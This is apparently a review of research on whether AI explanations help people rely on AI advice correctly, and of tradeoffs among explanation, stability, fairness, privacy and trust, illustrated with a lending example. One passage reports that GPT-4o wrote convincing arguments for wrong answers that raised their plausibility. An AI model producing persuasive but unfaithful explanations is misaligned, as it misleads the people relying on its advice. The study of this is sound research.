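In most experiments, explanations have made people follow an AI's advice more often without making them much better at rejecting wrong advice. There are exceptions, and one theory is that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check.

Researchers hope that explanations will help people notice when an AI's advice is wrong. For example, the bank's software might advise the loan officer to refuse an applicant and give low income as the main reason. The officer could then notice that someone had typed £3,000 instead of £30,000, and overrule the software. Without the reason, the officer might have missed the error.

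To test whether explanations help people rely on AI correctly, an experiment needs a group that sees the AI's prediction without an explanation, because the prediction alone often improves people's decisions. The AI must also be wrong in a known share of cases. If it were always right, an explanation that persuaded everyone to follow the AI's advice would look perfect. Ideally, participants also make a decision before they see the advice, as in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment.

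### When people and the AI are equally accurate

If an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, an explanation can improve their decisions just by making them follow its advice more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, list eight earlier results in which explanations helped people but the AI would have done better alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI was right 87% of the time.

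Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either words highlighted by LIME or a short argument written by a person.

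On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88%. Based on the spread of the scores, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.5 points, so the highlights are unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than a point. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. They might have looked more helpful if compared with the AI's answer alone, because the confidence score already warns people when the AI is more likely to be wrong.

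On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. The average hid these opposite effects. Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent the drop in accuracy by also showing the case for the AI's second-choice answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

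### Seeing how a model works

Showing people a readable model can make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated flat prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same flats and essentially the same predictions, but some also saw the model's formula. The simplest version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

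People who saw the simple formula were better at predicting the model's output. They did not follow the model more closely on ordinary flats, although this would have made their estimates more accurate. Near the end, participants saw a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The model's prediction for this flat was far too high, with the bathrooms alone adding $1.05 million. People who had seen a formula corrected this mistake less than people who had not.

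A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. The difference disappeared in the third, where people estimated every price before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the flat. The finding is well replicated, but it comes from one kind of model and a few unusual flats, some invented.

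In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people think for themselves, with 199 participants. They asked people to decide before seeing the AI's advice, made them wait for it, or showed it only on request. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a bank that chose software by its loan officers' ratings would probably reject those designs.

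### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

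Explanations made almost no difference to either comparison:

| Comparison | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. But the table mostly compares different experiments, so it could hide a benefit if researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks. Randomly assigning people within one experiment to get explanations or not avoids this problem. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) also found no improvement in performance when people got explanations with the AI's predictions instead of the predictions alone.

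Explanations may do more for trust than for correct reliance. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust.

The newest pooled evidence is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI and pool their 1,955 results. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, improvements over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = .002).

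The researchers call this finding exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Comparing people who used the AI with people working alone also can't show whether explanations helped users spot wrong advice. If the AI was usually better than the people, they could have improved their results just by following it more often.

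### Explanations written by language models

Fluent explanations can increase reliance without improving decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a pupil would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. With two tasks and four conditions, including the one without an explanation, there were eight groups of 40 people.

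The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (p = .44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase fell just short of significance for persuasive explanations and was smaller still for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found those unconvincing. In an unplanned analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which would explain why accuracy stayed the same.

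Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations had no benefit on one task and a large benefit on another. In their first study, 27 students solved puzzles by choosing the missing picture in a pattern. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing either a text explanation or a heatmap.

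| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer improved accuracy, while the explanation improved only confidence.

A second study divided 100 students into five groups of 20, one without AI and four with an AI that was right on six of every ten puzzles. The group without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the four groups with it solved between 53.5% and 60.5% and did not differ significantly from one another. When the AI was wrong, students who saw a written explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the AI's probability for each option.

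The differences in error recovery across the four groups were not significant (p = .055), and each percentage comes from only 80 decisions. The two groups being compared also saw predictions from different models, on puzzles that the researchers had chosen separately for each group, either of which could have caused the gap. The study is too small to show whether explanations did harm.

In the third study, 80 students, 20 in each group, answered ten LSAT questions with predictions from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six of them.

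| Shown to students | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and model-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Prediction and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the model-written explanations followed right advice more often and corrected more of the wrong advice. They were the only group to beat the 60% they would have scored by always following the AI. About 16 points of their 24-point advantage over the prediction-only group came from following right advice, and the other 8 from correcting mistakes. They still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

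The advantage in accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but it needs to be replicated with more people and more questions. The evidence on correcting mistakes is weaker, with 38 corrections out of 80 compared with 22 out of 80. The paper also reports identical test results for error correction and overall accuracy, so one of them may be a copying error. The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option, so students may have seen a good case for the right answer even when the model had chosen another.

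### Does it matter how easy the answer is to check?

One proposed reconciliation is that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. Fok and Weld, who both worked on Bansal and colleagues' experiments, argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations are useful only if they let people verify the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) used mazes to study the effort of checking. Finding a way through a large maze can take a long time, but following a suggested route to see whether it hits a wall takes much less. In the study, people's reliance on wrong advice depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much they could earn.

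This account fits Marusich and colleagues' results well. An explanation can show that a pupil studies hard and has never failed a class, but checking those facts doesn't reveal whether the pupil passed. Similarly, an explanation may help a loan officer notice a mistyped income, but it gives the officer no way to check whether the applicant will repay.

Factual questions are different because people can look up the answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. The model's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

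| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(People agreed more with wrong answers than right ones at the start because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

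Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Most people never clicked on any source. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who clicked on a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so part of that difference may be because those who clicked were more careful.

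Some explanations also contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, but the result matches the account's prediction, since readers could find the mistake from the explanation alone.

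The account fits Cohen and colleagues' results less well. A reader can check an argument about a logic question against the text, which might explain why the model-written explanations helped. But the expert-written ones should have been just as easy to check, and students who saw them scored 17 points lower. Those explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study, where they had not helped either. The visual puzzle results also fit poorly. A rule such as "each row adds one triangle" seems easy to check against a picture, so the account could have predicted a benefit. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words into shapes takes effort, which would make the results consistent with the account, but nobody measured that effort.

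Even when an explanation is easy to check, people also need to see a reason to check it. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, anyone who read the formula could see that it added $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom flat. Many people seem to have missed the problem until a warning drew their attention to it.

In a proper test, researchers would measure how long people take to solve each problem and to check each explanation, then predict where explanations will help before running the main experiment. Without those measurements, they could too easily decide afterwards that an explanation that failed was hard to check.

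### Do experts do better?

Most of these participants were online workers or students, and a professional might notice mistakes that they missed. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, however, people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, and the gap was the same for experts and non-experts (*g* = −0.23).

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were more accurate, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, they did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people classified bird photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also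 better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, explanations may be least able to help people who are bad at the task, even though they need the most help.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in competitive matches. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. They would have been right 77.6% of the time if they had always chosen the better of the two AI answers, which nobody could have done reliably.

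The players rarely relied on the AI wrongly. They switched to a wrong answer in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right, and failed to use a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped. But when one of the AI systems repeated their wrong answer, they failed to switch to the correct one 64.5% of the time.

Explanations don't seem to have been the main reason for the players' success. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted why teams revised their answers. Agreement between the AI systems accounted for 54.8% of these decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0% and explanations for only 4.4%. Experts who can't recall an answer may recognise it when they see it, and can then easily check it without an explanation.

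Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. But every team saw the explanations, so there was no comparison group that saw only the AI's predictions. The AI systems may also have cited clues more often when they had the right answer, which could explain the difference.

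## Which goals conflict with one another, and must they?

A bank that improves its explanations in one respect often makes them worse in another. How much it can do about this depends on what causes the conflict.

A *proved* conflict follows from mathematics. For example, when base rates differ between groups, no model can equalise every measure of fairness unless its predictions are close to perfect. A *practical* conflict appears in experiments or on particular datasets, and better design might remove it. Accuracy and interpretability conflict in this way, because how much accuracy a readable model loses depends on the data and on which readable models the developer tries. Persuasive explanations and correct reliance also conflict in this way. An *apparent* conflict arises when two measures assess different things, as when comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank the same explanations in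 opposite orders.

### Useful advice and stable explanations

Two almost identical loan applicants should presumably get almost identical explanations, and each explanation should help the applicant get a loan. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models no attribution method can always meet both requirements.

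The theorem uses undemanding definitions of recourse and stability. An attribution provides recourse if, whenever an applicant could get a good enough result by changing their features by at most a distance δ, it points in any direction that would work. An attribution is stable if it is continuous, meaning that it never jumps when the input changes slightly. The theorem also assumes that the applicant's benefit depends only on the model's outputs and that the features can vary by more than δ.

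Suppose the bank makes loans of up to £5,000 and secured loans of £15,000 or more, and its model refuses every request in between. Applicants are willing to change the amount they request by up to £6,000. The attribution is one number, negative for "ask for less" and positive for "ask for more".

| Amount requested | What would work | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| £8,000 | Asking for less | Must be negative |
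| £10,000 | Asking for less or for more | Must not be zero |
| £12,000 | Asking for more | Must be positive |

If the attribution changes smoothly between £8,000 and £12,000, it has to pass through zero, and it can only do so between £9,000 and £11,000, because outside that range only one direction of change gets the applicant a loan. But applicants within the range can get a loan by changing the amount in either direction, and a zero would suggest that neither works. Otherwise the attribution has to jump, so that the bank tells someone who wants £9,999 to ask for less and someone who wants £10,001 to ask for more.

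Fokkema and colleagues show the same problem with a program that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. One rejected picture would have been accepted with a darker background, but none of the explanations showed this. Gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave them all a tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave them all a large positive one. Anyone who followed these scores would have changed the whole picture evenly or not at all, which would have left the contrast unchanged.

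The theorem shows only that such models exist. The bank's scorecard is not one of them, because more income and less debt help every refused applicant. More generally, an explanation that points to the nearest approved profile is both stable and useful if the approved profiles form a *convex* region, meaning that the model would also approve any blend of two approved applications. The loan amounts don't meet this condition, since the model approves £5,000 and £15,000 but not £10,000. Most neural networks probably don't meet it either.

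The bank can also change the kind of explanation it gives. Fokkema and colleagues suggest offering a set of options, such as "ask for £5,000 or less, or for £15,000 or more", which could be the same for everyone in the middle. They also suggest describing the decision with different features, so that the advice becomes "move further away from £10,000", which is stable and always works. If the bank still has to choose between stability and recourse, they put recourse first. That seems right for a refused applicant, who gains nothing from stable advice that doesn't work.

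### Attributions that add up and questions about changes

SHAP's values add up to the difference between the applicant's result and the average result of a comparison group. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call this property *completeness*. They combine it with *linearity*, which requires each feature's attribution to depend only on that feature's own effect when the model just adds up a separate effect for each feature. They prove that, for flexible models, methods with both properties, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can be no better than guessing at showing what a change to a feature would do.

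An example with one feature is enough to show why. Suppose three models estimate an applicant's chance of repayment from income alone. The applicant earns £30,000. Half of the comparison group earns £10,000 and the other half earns £60,000.

| Income | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| £28,000 | 48% | 52% | 48% |
| **£30,000 (the applicant)** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |
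| £32,000 | 52% | 48% | 52% |
| £60,000 | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Comparison group's average | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| SHAP value for income | −10 | −10 | +10 |

Models 1 and 2 produce the same attribution, but a £2,000 pay rise would help the applicant under Model 1 and hurt them under Model 2. Model 3 gives the same output as Model 1 for the applicant and anyone on a similar income, but the two models' attributions have opposite signs.

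The proof generalises this trick. Whatever a model does near the applicant, someone can choose its outputs further away so that the attribution comes out as any number they like. Now suppose an applicant uses the attribution to test whether a pay rise would hurt. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting harm when there is some, specificity is the chance of raising no alarm when there is none, and both refer to the worst case among all the possible models. The theorem then gives:

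specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, so the attribution guarantees nothing better.

The result applies to flexible models such as neural networks, but not to linear models, and it requires a comparison group with at least some members outside the range of changes in question. Real networks might behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained small ones on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images. The tests used only 20 examples from each dataset, so the comparison between methods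 is rough, but the results agree with the theory.

This conflict is better classed as proved than as apparent. It could look apparent because SHAP's −10 correctly answers a different question, how the applicant compares with other people. But many people want the same number to answer both questions, and no improvement to SHAP could make it do so, because the attribution doesn't contain the information about the pay rise.

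The bank can get that information by rerunning the model with an income of £32,000. The gradient is also reliable for tiny changes. Checking many features over a range of values takes more runs. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, with ten features and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that are sensitive to a 5% change, with no false alarms.

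### Short explanations of complicated models

If a model's decisions depend on many features, an explanation that names only a few is incomplete. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone with at least three of five warning signs, and each sign is present in half of all applicants, independently of the others. The table shows how often the best rule that uses only some of the signs would agree with the model.

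| Signs in the rule | Highest possible fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 5 | 100% |

No explanation method can beat these figures, because applicants who match on the named signs can get different decisions. Brevity and fidelity therefore provably conflict for a given model and a fixed form of explanation.

A short explanation can still be complete if it takes the right form, such as "at least three of the five signs." The bank can also make a narrower claim by telling an applicant that their first three signs were enough for a refusal, whatever the other two showed. That explanation is short and true, but it doesn't describe what happens to other applicants, and a reader may wrongly assume it does.

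Feature rankings are a popular way to shorten an explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. The proof starts from the Rashomon set, the set of nearly equally good models.

The two records of missed payments from the toy model illustrate this, if "stable" means that the ranking stays the same after retraining and "complete" means that it has no ties. The bank's current model might rely mainly on the credit bureau's record, while an equally accurate retrained model might rely mainly on the bank's own record. A faithful ranking would put the bureau's record first for the current model and second for the retrained one, so it would not be stable. The obvious solution is to give up completeness and report the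 two records as tied, or as a single reason called "missed payments". Applicants would probably find that easier to understand.

### Fairness constraints and accuracy

Requiring equal approval rates can reduce accuracy even if the model predicts perfectly. In the earlier lending example, a perfect model would approve 50% of one group of 1,000 applicants and 80% of the other. To equalise the approval rates, the bank would have to make at least 300 wrong decisions, either by refusing people who would repay or by approving people who would default. That is 15% of all applicants. In general:

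lowest possible error rate = smaller group's share of applicants × gap in base rates

With the COMPAS base rates and two groups of equal size, the minimum would be 6%.

This conflict is proved for statistical parity, but not for fairness constraints in general. A perfect model has no errors, so it satisfies equalised odds without losing accuracy. With an imperfect model, equalising the error rates usually lowers accuracy, but the bank may be able to reduce the loss by collecting better data on the group it predicts badly. The calculation also depends on the recorded outcomes being correct. If arrests exaggerate the difference in offending between two groups, some of the lost accuracy is accuracy at predicting arrests rather than offending.

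### Explanations that people like

A developer who keeps the explanations that people rate highest can end up keeping false ones. On *ERASER*'s film reviews, a developer choosing by agreement with people would have preferred attention weights to LIME, even though LIME was more faithful.

In an experiment by Palta and colleagues on common-sense questions, arguments for a wrong answer made it seem more plausible, but arguments for the right answer lowered its plausibility rating, by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it. A developer who rewarded a language model for raising an answer's rating would therefore have rewarded arguments for wrong answers and penalised those for right ones.

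GPT-4o wrote the arguments on both sides. Palta and colleagues picked it because four people compared arguments from four models and most often chose GPT-4o's as the most believable and the best at explaining the answer. The experiment measured how persuasive the arguments were, not whether they were faithful to anything the model had done, so it is only indirect evidence about explanations. But a model that can argue convincingly for and against the same answer could do the same for a loan decision.

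The conflict is practical, because an explanation can be both true and convincing. It arises when people's approval is the only test. The bank could first discard explanations that fail a test of faithfulness and then let applicants choose among the rest.

### Disclosure, trust and appeals

People may think less of a decision when they are told that an AI took part in it. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people saw AI judges as less fair than human ones. A court that is open about using AI may therefore seem less fair than one that lets people assume a human decided. The experiments measured perceived fairness rather than trust, but the two are likely to rise and fall together here.

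This conflict also seems practical, since the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave people a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. People's preference for human judges had more to do with expecting them to be accurate and thorough than with doubting that the parties could have their say. That suggests a court could gain more by showing that its system is accurate than by adding a friendlier way to submit comments.

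Explanations can raise trust considerably. Researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with help from AI. Some got an explanation of how the AI worked, some got an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got neither. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

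| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers attribute most of the link between explanations and trust, 61–72%, to people feeling that the court respected them.

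It is unclear whether the lower intention to appeal is good, because the average doesn't show which people were discouraged. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 20 of them because the court made a mistake, and 60 people appeal, including 12 of those 20. An explanation that reduced the number of appeals to 45 would be helpful if all 12 still appealed and harmful if only 5 did. A better experiment would put errors into half of the rulings and check whether explanations discouraged only appeals against the correct ones.

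One purpose of explaining a ruling is to let people challenge it. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) discuss the right to an explanation as a response to concerns that litigants cannot contest the opaque AI that courts use. An explanation that made people feel respected but gave them nothing to check would defeat that purpose. The conflict between trust and justified appeals is best treated as practical for now, since a court could design its explanations to list the facts that someone should verify before deciding whether to appeal.

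How people react in real cases is unknown. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI evaluations, found no study of the effects on people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system.

### Explanations and privacy

Explanations can leak training data. This is clearest when the explanation is a similar past applicant, because it shows one customer another customer's income and debts. The counterfactual method What-If has this problem because its targets are real applicants. Other explanations leak less obviously, but someone who collects enough of them may be able to infer whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

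Some leakage of private data is hard to avoid, because a model learns from people's records and an explanation reveals something about the model. But the amount depends on how the explanations are designed, so the conflict between explanation and privacy is mostly practical. A bank, for example, could describe an invented applicant instead of a real one, or limit how many explanations one person can request.

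### Perceived fairness and fair outcomes

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested what happens when an explanation reveals that a model uses gender. They asked 600 online participants to decide whether 14 short biographies described professors or teachers. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, eight of which were right. The other six followed a gender stereotype, classifying three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

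One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "dance". The researchers had trained two simple models on different vocabularies, so each set of highlights was faithful to a real model.

In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people who saw explanations with gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for those who saw job-related words. They were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override its recommendations. Across these two groups, people who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, while those who gave the highest overrode 31%. But the extra overrides were no more accurate. Overall accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0%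 with gendered words, with no significant differences.

Without explanations, people mistook women professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than they did men professors. Seeing the gendered words reduced this gap to 9.7 points, while seeing the job-related words widened it. People who saw the gendered words overrode more of the recommendations that matched the stereotype, whether or not those were right, but they didn't get better at spotting mistakes.

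Overriding more of the recommendations that matched the stereotype did not lower accuracy because of how the biographies were chosen. Half of those 12 recommendations were wrong, so overriding more of them at random would, on average, correct as many decisions as it spoiled. If an AI were right 90% of the time, overriding its recommendations in the same way would spoil many more decisions than it corrected.

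The conflict between fairness and trust in this study is only apparent, even though honest explanations about gender seem to reduce trust. Both models made identical recommendations, so their outcomes were equally fair, yet their ratings differed by a full point. The ratings measure whether people approve of the information a model uses, whereas the gap in error rates measures which group suffers more of the mistakes. Lower trust may also be appropriate when an explanation reveals that a model relies on gender.

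Other experiments support this reading. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) covers a study in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that an outcome was unequal, and raised it when they helped people see that it was equal. To help decision-makers with outcomes, Schoeffer and colleagues suggest telling them directly about the system's fairness properties. For example, the bank could show its loan officers the error rates for women and men.

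### Conflicts and remedies

| Goals | Kind of conflict | What eases it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful advice and stability | Proved for some models | Offer several options, or describe the decision with other features |
| Attributions that add up and answers about changes | Proved for flexible models | Make the change and run the model again |
| Brevity and a full description | Proved for a fixed form of explanation | Make a narrower claim, or use a more suitable form |
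| Faithful, stable and complete rankings | Proved when features overlap | Allow ties |
| Different measures of group fairness | Proved when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect | Decide which errors matter most |
| Equal approval rates and accuracy | Proved when base rates differ | Check the recorded outcomes, or choose another fairness measure |
| Accuracy and interpretability | Practical | Try several kinds of readable model |
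| Faithfulness and plausibility | Practical | Test faithfulness before asking people what they prefer |
| Persuasive explanations and correct reliance | Practical | Make the answer easier to check |
| Disclosure of AI use and trust | Practical | Give people a hearing and understandable reasons |
| Trust in rulings and justified appeals | Practical, on present evidence | List the facts that people should verify |
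| Explanations and privacy | Mostly practical | Use invented examples and limit requests |
| Perceived fairness and equal error rates | Apparent | Report error rates for each group |
| Different measures of faithfulness | Mostly apparent | State the explanation's claim before choosing a measure |
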